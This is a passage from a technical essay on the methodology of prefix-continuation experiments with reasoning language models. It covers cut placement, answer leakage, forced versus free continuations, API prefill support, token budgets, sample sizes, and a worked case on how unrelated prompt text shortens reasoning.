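The mismatch can be larger between models. Scalena and colleagues found that gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled on its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%, depending on the benchmark. A cut at 30% would usually come after that point for gemma and before it for gpt-oss.

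Percentages have a second problem, which appears even within one condition. The 25% point of a response depends on the response's final length, and length is related to success. Suppose all responses to a problem share their first 100 tokens. Half then take a short route and finish correctly at 200 tokens, and the other half take a long route and finish wrongly at 800, so accuracy is 50%. A 25% cut keeps 50 tokens of each short response, which is before the routes divide, and 200 tokens of each long response, which is already on the wrong route. New continuations succeed half the time from the 50-token prefixes and never from the 200-token prefixes. Accuracy therefore falls to 25%, although the condition hasn't changed.

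To avoid this, the experimenter should use a rule that could be applied while the response was being written, such as cutting after a fixed number of tokens or at the first statement of a strategy. A(0, 0) equals ordinary accuracy only under rules of this kind. Iwase and colleagues cut by percentage, and the accuracy of their new endings was within a few points of the original accuracy in most of their 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.90 originally. The cutting rule may partly explain this gap. An experimenter who sees a gap that large should find its cause before crossing any conditions.

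### How early a prefix settles the outcome

Where to cut also depends on when in a response its outcome becomes more or less fixed. The evidence on this varies widely by task and measurement method.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether four open models refuse or comply with harmful and harmless requests. For each request, they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every prefix. The paper defines "continuation variance" as the average of 4q(1 − q) across prefixes, where q is the share of a prefix's responses that refuse. It is 0 when the responses from each prefix all agree, and it would average 0.875 if each response were a coin flip. It was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut for every model. A prefix scores 0.44 if just one of its eight responses differs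 from the rest, so for most prefixes all eight responses must have agreed.

The request may determine the model's decision before any reasoning begins, so low variance after a prefix doesn't prove that the prefix determined it. That seems likely here, because Ri and colleagues could predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

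In an accuracy experiment, one can separate the two by comparing the variance after the cut with the variance before any text. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and solves it with probability q from a given prefix, then

share settled by the prefix = 1 − (average of q(1 − q)) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and half of the prefixes cut from its responses lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If q is the success rate from a given prefix and p is the overall success rate, the average of q(1 − q) is 0.09 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the prefix accounts for 64% of the variance in success. When q is estimated from n continuations per prefix, q(1 − q) is too small on average, and multiplying it by n / (n − 1) corrects this. The measure applies when the model continues its own prefixes under the same condition that produced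 them, and it is undefined for problems the model always or never solves.

The answer to a maths problem can still change later in a response than the decision to refuse can. Iwase and colleagues varied where they cut GPT-OSS-20B's responses and measured how often the new ending reached the same answer as the original.

| Benchmark | Correct answer repeated, cut at 25% / 50% / 75% | Wrong answer repeated, cut at 25% / 50% / 75% |
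|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.0 / 78.6 / 87.8 | 17.1 / 28.6 / 42.6 |
| HMMT Feb 2026 | 60.2 / 67.8 / 78.3 | 12.3 / 18.1 / 29.7 |
| Brumo 2025 | 67.6 / 74.8 / 82.8 | 16.5 / 18.3 / 39.0 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0 / 48.1 / 55.4 | 5.9 / 8.6 / 14.0 |

Some of the difference between the columns would exist even without a prefix, because all correct answers to a problem are the same and wrong ones vary. The rise within each column is better evidence of the extra text's effect. Even when cut at 75%, most wrong traces ended in a different answer the second time.

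Scalena and colleagues' results suggest that models settle on answers much sooner. They cut traces from three models after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths, one sentence usually produced most of the increase in confidence, with a median jump 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They call this sentence the commitment boundary. They then altered 20% of the numbers in the same model's AIME 2025 traces. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed numbers in the text up to the boundary and forced an answer there, compared with 95% when they changed only numbers after it.

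These findings look so different from the table for two reasons. First, Scalena and colleagues' filter favours traces that end on the correct answer, and Iwase and colleagues also found correct answers to be fairly stable. Second, Scalena and colleagues forced an answer at each cut, while Iwase and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning. *VERS* tests this second difference directly on 387 questions. Stopping when four successive forced answers agreed gave lower accuracy than letting the model continue from the same text, so some answers that looked settled were wrong, and the model would have corrected them if it had continued.

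Ballon and colleagues measured recovery from bad prefixes. They cut traces from Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and the much larger MMLU-Pro. With answers forced at each cut, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model, and rose fastest after the 60% point. Most of the gain came from the content of the text. Across both benchmarks, full traces added 18 to 33 percentage points, while the same tokens in random order added at most 11. Reasoning of equal length from a different question added at most 3 points and sometimes lowered accuracy by as much as 18.

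A second, usually stronger, model then continued prefixes from which the first model gave a wrong forced answer. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer in 43–68% of cases from the 20% cut, but only 26–50% from the 80% cut. It repeated the first model's wrong answer in 15–33% of cases from the 20% cut and 30–57% from the 80% cut. Longer prefixes seem harder to recover from. But each cut includes only the questions the first model was still getting wrong at that point, and those it still gets wrong at 80% are probably harder, which would also lower the recovery rate.

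### What a null result at a late cut means

If a prefix has nearly settled the outcome, changing the continuation condition can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose the changed condition lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points for prefixes whose outcome is still open and has no effect on the others. The continuation effect is then −0.10 at an early cut where half the prefixes are open, but −0.02 at a late cut where a tenth are. With 1,000 independent continuations in each arm and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.02, so the experimenter would probably not detect the effect at the late cut.

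This null result would show only that the condition does little harm in the last part of the response. The condition could have done a lot of harm earlier, and with a late cut that harm counts towards the prefix effect. Researchers who report that "the model continues equally well under both conditions" should also report how much of the response was left to continue, and preferably the share of variance explained by the prefix.

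A late cut is still useful for questions about the end of a response. Rodionov and colleagues removed only the last 64 tokens of each trace because they wanted to test whether the model would stop or keep checking, which was still undetermined at that point. An effect on accuracy at a late cut would also be worth reporting, because it would show that the condition can change whether a nearly finished response ends up correct.

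### Checking for leaked answers

A prefix may already contain the final answer, which the model can then copy without further reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* measured how much this matters by giving a second model successively longer parts of a first model's trace. For AIME, where answers are whole numbers, a program searched each prefix for the correct answer as a standalone number. When the second model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came at or after the point where that number appeared, but when it could keep reasoning, 88.11% came before that point.

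So forced answers on such problems mostly measure whether the answer is already in the text, while free continuations mostly don't. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the answer appeared in the text, probably because the second model could often answer correctly on its own.

Searching a prefix for the whole answer can miss a partial leak. In ZebraLogic puzzles, which ask for a grid of linked facts such as who lives in which house, 40.1% of the first correct forced answers came before the full solution had appeared in the prefix. But on average, 82.8% of the solution's parts were already there when the second model first succeeded, so it had little left to work out. With free continuation, the average was 37.7%.

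A workable check has several steps:

1. Search every prefix for the correct answer, including equivalent forms such as 0.5 for 1/2. Use another model as a judge where text matching won't work, as *Reasoning that Travels* did for MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic.
2. Read a sample of the matches. A small number such as 12 can turn up in the working by chance.
3. Search for wrong candidate answers as well, since a model can copy those just as easily.
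4. For answers with several parts, count how many parts have appeared.
5. Report the share of prefixes with a leak at each cut, separately for the two source conditions.

It is better to report a descriptive breakdown of results for leaked and unleaked prefixes than to delete the leaked ones. Responses that reach an answer early are often on easier problems, so deleting them changes the sample, and changes it more for the condition that reaches answers sooner. If leaks are common, it is also better to move the cut earlier for every response.

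### Using several cuts

The split depends on where the cut falls, so the experimenter should try several cuts. For traces as long as Qwen3.5-27B's, reasonable choices would be 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, plus one cut at an event such as the first stated strategy. The experimenter should cut the same saved responses at every point, so that differences between neighbouring cuts don't come from using different responses. If the report needs a single headline split, the experimenter should choose its cut before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the preferred explanation.

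The results are best plotted as accuracy against cut position in tokens. A(0, 0) and A(1, 1) are horizontal lines, and the two mixed scores are curves running from one line to the other. The curves are steepest where writing under condition 1 most helps or hurts accuracy. The graph is much easier to interpret with three more curves underneath, showing the share of responses already finished at each cut, the share containing a candidate answer, and the share of variance settled.

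Error bars should come from resampling whole problems, because continuations of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Iwase and colleagues found that treating each continuation as independent would have made their standard errors two to four times too small.

Plotting accuracy across several cuts can also reveal faults that a single cut would miss. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between the 90% and 100% cuts. They attributed the drop to the 27% of its traces that contained a formatting command for boxing the answer, because this command pushed the forced answer towards option A.

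## Running the continuations and scoring them

Once the experimenter has a set of prefixes, the model continues each one under both conditions and a grader scores the answers. Most mistakes at this stage are simple, such as omitting a marker or leaving the token limit at its default, but they can change accuracy as much as the condition does.

### The steps in order

1. Build the prompt for the continuation condition and put the prefix inside the model's reasoning section, with nothing after it.
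2. Check that the prefix consists of the same tokens that the model originally generated.
3. Generate continuations under both conditions with the same sampling settings and new random seeds.
4. Score the final answers without telling the grader which condition or prefix source they came from.

A chat template adds the markers that separate the prompt from the model's response. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to its Transformers library, recommends `continue_final_message` for prefilling. This setting removes the markers that end the last message, so the model continues from that text. `add_generation_prompt` instead opens a new message, so the model treats the prefix as a finished reply and starts another one.

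Some reasoning models have chat templates that delete reasoning text from assistant messages, or close the reasoning section before the message content begins. A prefix supplied as ordinary content may then end up where the model writes its final answer, and the model will probably finish in a few lines. The experimenter should print the full prompt as text and read it before generating anything.

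The tokens can also change when software converts saved text back into tokens. Many tokenisers join a space to the word that follows it, so a prefix that ends in a space gives the model a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data. When Anthropic's models still accepted prefills, its API returned an error for any that ended in a space. Saving the token IDs along with the text keeps the tokens the same. Two models with different tokenisers can share only the text, so it's best to cut the prefix at a line break or the end of a sentence.

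The sampling settings include the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the token limit. If the original responses had a limit of 32,000 tokens and the prefix has 1,000, the continuation should get 31,000. The experimenter should send the requests for all four scores in random order, so that a change on the server doesn't affect one condition more than the other.

The grader needs only the question, the final answer and the reference answer. The program that extracts the answer should ignore the prefix, which may contain a candidate answer that the model later rejected. Unfinished and unreadable responses count as wrong in every arm, and the experimenter should report how many each arm had.

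A grading program that doesn't take the condition as input can still treat conditions differently if they lead to different formatting. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, found such a bug in their own pipeline. The pipeline removed closing braces from the end of an answer before it removed full stops, so an answer ending in `}.` kept its brace and counted as wrong. Fixing this changed 90 grades, all for forced answers.

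### Which services allow it

Open-weight models give the most control because the experimenter can build the token sequence and send it to a local server's plain completion interface, which applies no chat template. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang also have a `continue_final_message` option for chat requests. The hosted service Huawei Cloud (2026) accepts the same option, with `add_generation_prompt` set to false. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes a function for checking whether a provider accepts prefills for a given model, though a model that accepts a prefilled answer may not accept prefilled reasoning.

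DeepSeek's hosted models accept both. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the user sets `prefix` to true on the last assistant message and puts the partial reasoning in a separate field. This feature is in beta and has its own web address. The partial reasoning has to go in the last message because, in an example from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API ignores reasoning attached to an earlier turn.

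Some of DeepSeek's settings depend on others. Temperature has no effect in thinking mode. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. For deepseek-v4-pro in thinking mode, it is 0.95 with tool calling on and 1.0 with it off, whatever value the user sends, so comparing responses with and without tools would also change the sampling rule. The default token limit rises from 64K to 128K at the highest reasoning effort, so an experiment on reasoning effort should set the limit explicitly.

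Anthropic's current models don't allow the experiment. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that prefilling the assistant message returns an error, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 as having the same API as 5.1. Users can send back complete blocks of earlier reasoning, but *Preserved thinking* explains that a block works only if the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. Moving a block to a different prompt, which a crossed score requires, either causes an error or makes the API drop the block, depending on a setting. The API also drops blocks that a newly chosen model can't read, always without an error. The response includes a list of dropped blocks, but an experimenter who overlooked it would think that the model had continued a prefix when it had started afresh.

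With a closed model, one could instead paste the partial reasoning into the user's message and ask the model to continue it. This is a different experiment, because the model then treats the text as something the user wrote and may start again or comment on it.

### Continuing each prefix under its own condition

Before continuing any prefixes under the other condition, the experimenter should continue each condition's prefixes under that same condition and compare A(0, 0) and A(1, 1) with the accuracies of uninterrupted responses. If A(0, 0) is 0.66 and uninterrupted responses under condition 0 score 0.71, the set-up has lowered accuracy by five percentage points, and the experimenter can't assume it lowers the other three scores by the same amount.

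The original responses can make this test more sensitive. Each response's original ending is one sampled continuation of its prefix, so the experimenter can compare the old and new endings for each prefix. This removes the random variation from which prefixes were sampled. Filtering the responses or cutting them at a percentage of their length would bias this comparison too.

A mismatch doesn't identify the fault, but the continuations often do.

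| Fault | What the continuations look like |
|---|---|
| The template closed the message after the prefix | The model starts a new reply or repeats the problem. |
| The prefix is outside the reasoning section | Continuations are very short, or the model begins a second round of reasoning. |
| The server dropped the prefix | Continuations are as long as complete responses and never refer to earlier steps. |
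| The text became different tokens | The first word is often misspelled, repeated or missing. |
| The token limit is too low | More responses are unfinished than in the original run. |
| The sampling settings differ | Accuracy or length shifts even with an empty prefix. |

Two other checks need no grading. The tokens sent to the model should exactly match the original prompt followed by the first part of the original response. If the experimenter saved the model's next-token probabilities during the original run, those at the cut should match the new ones, apart from small rounding differences.

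Both conditions need the control, because a long prompt may hit a context limit that a short one doesn't. Passing the control shows that the software works when a model continues its own text. The control can't rule out that a model reacts differently to text from another source, which would affect only the mixed scores.

### Free continuation and forced answers

Forcing an answer at the cut takes much less compute than letting the model finish. Wang and Zhu compared the two methods on the same prefixes, using GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models, each Qwen3 model with thinking mode on and off. At each tenth of a trace, they sampled eight free continuations. To force an answer, they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" with an opening box command and let the model write at most 64 more tokens.

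On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B was correct in 92.4% of its free continuations from the 10% cut and 22.0% of its forced answers. Wang and Zhu call this difference the detection-extraction gap. The gap shrank to about 6 points at the 70% cut. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode at the 10% cut, at least six of the eight free continuations were correct on 70% of problems, while forced answers were correct on 34%.

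One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight of Qwen3-32B's free continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value in the calculation.

Wang and Zhu's explanation is that the inserted words shift the distribution of what the model writes next. They relate the gap to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. "The answer is correct" is one such event, so

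free accuracy − forced accuracy ≤ total variation distance between free and forced continuations

For GPT-OSS-120B at the 10% cut, the distance must be at least 0.70. But this inequality holds for any two ways of getting an answer, so it can't show what causes the gap. Wang and Zhu got better evidence by trying five suffixes on 100 problems. Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% depending on the wording. The gaps were also larger for suffixes that Wang and Zhu judged less natural, but they based this on their own rough ranking of the five suffixes.

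Much of the gap probably has a simpler cause, which is that the model has plenty of room to solve the problem after the cut. Qwen3-32B's free continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens. On problems the model could solve, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts was correct 87.6% of the time, almost the same as the 89.0% for continuations of the 10% prefix. Replacing 30% of the tokens in those prefixes with random ones lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points in a test on 50 problems. So I would not take the high success of free continuations at this cut as a sign that the model already had the answer. The prefix seems to matter more on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where voting among fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points below Wang and Zhu's method of voting among continuations.

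The other problem with forced answers is that the model may copy them from the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) studied this in corruption experiments, which put errors into part of a chain of thought and measure how much accuracy falls. On GSM8K school maths problems, errors in the last third of the chain cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did no harm. This is weak evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end, because these chains end with a sentence that gives the answer. When Garcia replaced that sentence with a placeholder, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

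Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each cell.

| Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong | 95% | 2% |

For this model, the answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it. Larger models copied the given answer less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave that wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time. The chains were also complete, whereas a prefix usually stops earlier. Still, if prefixes from one condition state a candidate answer more often, forcing the model to answer will turn that difference in wording into a difference in accuracy.

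Even a neutral-looking placeholder can distort the result. When Garcia replaced the answer sentence with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Phi-3-mini gave the negative of the number in 58 of 100 cases, and its accuracy was 41%, compared with 90% for a different placeholder.

Some evaluations skip generation and compare the probabilities of the answer letters at the next token. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on the ScienceQA multiple-choice questions. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy was 80.76%. When they added "Let me think step by step." but still compared the letters at the next token, accuracy fell to 45.48%, and A was the most probable letter on 94% of questions. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy rose to 75.24%,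 even with 215 of the 4,241 responses counted as wrong because they were unreadable.

The model's internal state still contained the information, since a simple classifier trained on that state after the added sentence chose correctly 78.94% of the time. The sentence had led the model towards writing an explanation, so the next token was a poor place to look for an answer letter. Li and colleagues found the same problem on several other datasets, but on MMBench the added sentence raised accuracy from 93.31% to 99.11%, so the direction of the effect isn't predictable. They advise scoring the output that the prompt asks for. Cutting a reasoning trace partway through puts the model in a similar position, because it is about to write more prose.

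The four crossed scores should therefore come from free continuations. Forced answers instead show what the model would answer if it had to stop at the cut. An experimenter who uses them should keep the suffix the same in every arm, repeat the test with a differently worded suffix, and check that forcing an answer after a complete trace gives the model's normal answer.

### Matching the token budget

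A longer prefix leaves less to write, so continuations may start succeeding after a particular step only because the rest of the solution now fits within the token limit. Suppose a solution takes 4,000 tokens and each continuation may have 1,000. Continuations of prefixes shorter than 3,000 tokens will fail and the rest will succeed, even if nothing special happens at token 3,000. Such a jump in the success rate is therefore not enough to show that a step "unlocked" the solution, as researchers sometimes claim.

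A restart baseline tests for this. The model attempts the problem from scratch, with a token limit equal to the prefix plus its continuation. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, defines the advantage of a prefix of t tokens as

advantage(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

where p(t; B) is the success rate of continuations with a budget of B tokens, and R(t + B) is the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total. A 3,072-token prefix with a 1,024-token continuation should compete against fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens.

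Bulut applied this to 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, which gave 178 problem-model pairs. Each pair had one trace, cut at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens. At each cut, the model wrote four continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, plus some extra tokens for the answer. The model also made four fresh attempts at each of four budgets: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

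Only one of the 178 cells was limited by its prefix, meaning that continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points, while fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens stayed below 75%. The result is a little less decisive than this count suggests, because the model never solved the problem reliably in 84 cells and solved it reliably from a prefix of 16 tokens or fewer in another 43. Only about 50 cells therefore had much chance of showing an unlocking step later in the trace, though one in 50 is still rare. Some of Ministral's apparent breakthroughs disappeared when Bulut raised the continuation budget to 4,096 tokens, because the model could then solve the same problems from a 16-token prefix.

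Bulut looked at 13 Ministral cells where continuations became reliable only at the last cut. In most of them, the prefix saved tokens, but the model could also have reached a solution by starting again with a larger budget. The matched budget fell within the range tested for fresh attempts in nine cells, and continuing beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 points. Part of that advantage may be luck, because Bulut had selected the cells for the success of their continuations. With the largest budget tested, fresh attempts reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cells.

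Small samples can also make a cut look like a breakthrough by chance. If the true success rate is 50%, at least three of four continuations succeed 31% of the time. With ten such cuts, sampled independently, at least one passes this test 98% of the time. Bulut required the next cut to pass as well, and took four more samples in doubtful cases.

A higher success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a prefix unlocked a solution. Continuations should succeed more often than fresh attempts with the same total budget, and the difference should remain when fresh attempts get larger budgets. The result should also hold in new samples, preferably with prefixes from other traces for the same problem. The evidence here comes from two small models on one kind of maths problem, and the answer may be different for large models on harder tasks.

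In a full crossed experiment, A(0, 0) equals the accuracy of fresh attempts under condition 0, so it serves as a restart baseline for the average prefix. This works only if every response has the same total limit. Claims about selected prefixes need a separate baseline, as do experiments where continuations get a smaller budget than the original responses did.

The token budget can also change which condition looks better. Excluding problems that the models solved almost at once, Ministral's fresh attempts solved 0%, 19%, 45% and 79% of problems as the budget rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while Gemma stayed at 10–12%. Gemma would therefore have looked better at 1,024 tokens, and Ministral much better at 8,192. If many continuations reach the limit, the experimenter should repeat at least part of the experiment with a larger budget.

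### How many problems, prefixes and continuations

To measure the continuation effect, the model continues the same prefix once under each condition, and the difference between the two scores is 1, 0 or −1. Averages of these paired differences vary because the condition matters more on some problems than on others, and more after some prefixes of the same problem than after others, and because each continuation involves chance.

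Call the variances from these sources σ²(problem), σ²(prefix) and σ²(pair). With n problems, m prefixes per problem and r pairs of continuations per prefix, the average difference has variance

[σ²(problem) + σ²(prefix) / m + σ²(pair) / (m r)] / n

More prefixes reduce the last two terms, and more continuations reduce only the last. Only adding problems reduces all three.

As an invented example, take variances of 0.04 between problems, 0.0625 between prefixes and 0.30 per continuation pair. The last figure is what one gets if q(1 − q), where q is the success rate from a prefix, averages 0.15 under each condition. With 300 problems, four prefixes each and four pairs per prefix, the variance is

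(0.04 + 0.0625/4 + 0.30/16) / 300 = 0.000248

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0157, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.1 percentage points. Using one prefix per problem and sixteen pairs uses the same number of continuations, but the margin grows to ±3.9 points.

| Problems | Prefixes per problem | Pairs per prefix | Total pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 16 | 4,800 | ±3.9 points |
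| 300 | 4 | 4 | 4,800 | ±3.1 points |
| 300 | 16 | 1 | 4,800 | ±2.8 points |
| 600 | 4 | 2 | 4,800 | ±2.4 points |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 480 | ±9.8 points |

With 300 problems, the margin cannot fall below ±2.3 points however many continuations are run, because the variance between problems remains. The last row, which is about the size of one year's AIME competition, shows why a five-point continuation effect on such a small set is weak evidence. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of three points with four prefixes and four pairs requires about 650 problems.

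The best number of pairs per prefix depends on cost. If a new prefix costs c(prefix) and a pair of continuations costs c(pair), the variance for a given budget and set of problems is lowest when

r = √[(σ²(pair) / σ²(prefix)) × (c(prefix) / c(pair))]

A prefix takes one response to generate and a pair takes two, so the compute ratio is about a half. In the example, r is √(4.8 × 0.5), or about 1.5. Two pairs per prefix is a sensible default, since with only one the experimenter can't separate variation between prefixes from chance in the continuations. A pilot run on a few dozen problems gives rough values for the variances.

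The prefix effect usually has a wider margin of error. Estimating it means comparing prefixes from different sources, which can be paired only by problem, so variation in success rates among each source's prefixes adds to the error.

The simplest way to get intervals for the four scores, both effects and the interaction is to resample whole problems. The experimenter draws 300 problems at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all the prefixes and continuations that belong to each one. The experimenter then recalculates all seven quantities and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval. Because every score comes from the same resampled problems, the intervals account for A(1, 0) entering both effects with opposite signs.

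In the example with four prefixes and four pairs, treating the 4,800 pairs as independent would give a margin of ±1.8 points instead of ±3.1. Results from different models on the same problem can also be wrongly treated as independent. Bulut's 178 cells come from 89 problems, so resampling should draw each problem together with both models' results. With only 30 problems, even this method tends to give intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

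## Worked case: unrelated text in the prompt

Rodionov and colleagues measured how much unrelated text in the prompt lowers accuracy and looked for the part of the reasoning that changes. They then had models continue fixed partial responses with and without the unrelated text, and found that it can change how a model continues the same reasoning. They didn't establish how much of the lost accuracy this explains, although a few more runs could have shown it.

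### The drop in accuracy and length

The olympiad problems come from IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 problems with short answers. The 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before each problem, between the labels "Old data" and "Old data ends". Rodionov and colleagues chose the plays so that a model could easily identify them as irrelevant and wouldn't try to use them. Every condition had the same limit of 80,000 reasoning tokens, and each model ran on a single provider, so neither a tighter limit nor a change of provider explains the results.

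| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |

The subject of the added text made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b 63.5%, and the traces were slightly shorter still.

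Shortening a model's reasoning substantially doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the added text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 24% and gpt-oss-120b's by 33%, but accuracy fell by only one or two points. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, distractors that resembled the question more closely led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, apparently because the models kept checking whether the distractors mattered.

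Rodionov and colleagues also tried instructing the models to use maximum effort. With the Shakespeare text still in the prompt, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%, although the average trace became slightly shorter. For gpt-oss-120b, it lengthened the traces by 14%, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

### Where the traces get shorter

About 91% of the shortening in Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 came after the first candidate answer. The share was 97% for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

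This suggests that the models reach a first answer much as before and then check it less. But quite different reasoning can lead to a first answer at about the same position, so similar positions don't rule out a change in approach. MATH-500 is also much easier than IMOAnswerBench. A model can skip most of its checking on easy problems and lose little accuracy, but its first answer is more likely to be wrong on olympiad problems.

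Rodionov and colleagues then labelled the steps in 500 of Qwen3-32B's traces from each condition. With the Shakespeare in the prompt, the model was more likely to end its reasoning immediately after stating a final answer (p = 0.0011). As with counts of words such as "Wait", only a fixed-text test can show whether the model had become more likely to stop after the same reasoning or had written solutions that seemed to need less checking.

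### Resampling the last 64 tokens

For the fixed-text test, Rodionov and colleagues took finished traces, removed the last 64 reasoning tokens, and had the model continue the same shortened traces with different amounts of unrelated text in the prompt. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. In the other cases it kept reasoning, often with a phrase such as "let me just check once more".

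Because the partial solution was identical in all three arms, this is good evidence of a continuation effect on stopping.

The results were less uniform in other models. The table gives the percentage of continuations that finished. The rows show how the model generated the trace, and the columns show the prompt under which it continued. The prompt in the last column contains four unrelated exchanges between a user and an assistant.

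| Model | Source of the trace | No added text | Shakespeare | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No added text | 12.2 | 14.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Shakespeare | 3.1 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No added text | 35.0 | 35.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Shakespeare | 16.1 | 16.1 | 34.2 |

Unrelated chat made both models stop more often. Shakespeare text had a smaller effect on stopping in Qwen3.5-27B and almost none in Gemma, even though it shortened Gemma's average MATH-500 trace by 36%. A higher chance of stopping near the end therefore doesn't explain Gemma's shorter traces. They probably result from a change earlier in the response, such as fewer or briefer checks.

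The "No added text" and "Shakespeare" columns also give all four crossed scores for each model, with stopping as the outcome instead of correctness. For Qwen3.5-27B, adding the Shakespeare plays to the prompt raises the stopping rate by 2.6 points on traces written without the plays and by 7.9 points on traces written with them. The prefix effect goes the other way. Starting from traces written with the plays lowers the stopping rate by 9.1 points when the model continues without the plays in the prompt and by 3.8 points when it continues with them.

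The cutting rule may explain this odd result. A trace written with the plays tends to end after fewer checks, so the model may be more likely to keep checking when it continues from 64 tokens before the end. As with percentage cuts, the cut's position depends on where the original trace stopped, so only comparisons within a row are easy to interpret.

### Confidence in identical reasoning

A model might stop sooner because it is more confident in its answer. Rodionov and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 traces. They again removed the last 64 tokens, then added a request to rate the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For traces written without added text, the model chose the top rating 62.0% of the time under the original prompt, 68.0% with 128 added tokens and 90.4% with 16,000.

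When the model rated traces written with the Shakespeare, it put 41.2% in the top category without the Shakespeare in the prompt and 85.4% with 16,000 added tokens. The same trace therefore received much higher ratings when unrelated text came before it, whichever condition the trace came from.

The effect was smaller but in the same direction when the model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. It also appeared when Rodionov and colleagues kept only the first half of each trace, so it isn't confined to nearly finished solutions. For half traces written without added text, the share of top ratings rose from 38.0% to 57.8%.

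These ratings fit the stopping results, but they don't show that confidence causes stopping, because the unrelated text could affect each separately. Rodionov and colleagues also didn't test whether the ratings matched the model's actual chance of being right, so a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate.

### Forcing another check

The experiment closest to the accuracy question used IMOAnswerBench. Rodionov and colleagues took complete traces written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of the reasoning. The model continued with the plays either still in the prompt or removed. The table gives accuracy, with average reasoning tokens in brackets.

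| Model | Shakespeare, no added check | Added check, Shakespeare kept | Added check, Shakespeare removed | Problem alone, no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% (6,252) | 68.3% (8,058) | 71.8% (10,301) | 72.7% (9,240) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% (16,415) | 68.5% (18,191) | 69.3% (19,865) | 74.5% (28,771) |

Both models checked for longer and scored higher with the plays removed. The text before the cut was identical, so the accuracy difference comes from how the models continued. Including the plays lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for Gemma and 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B.

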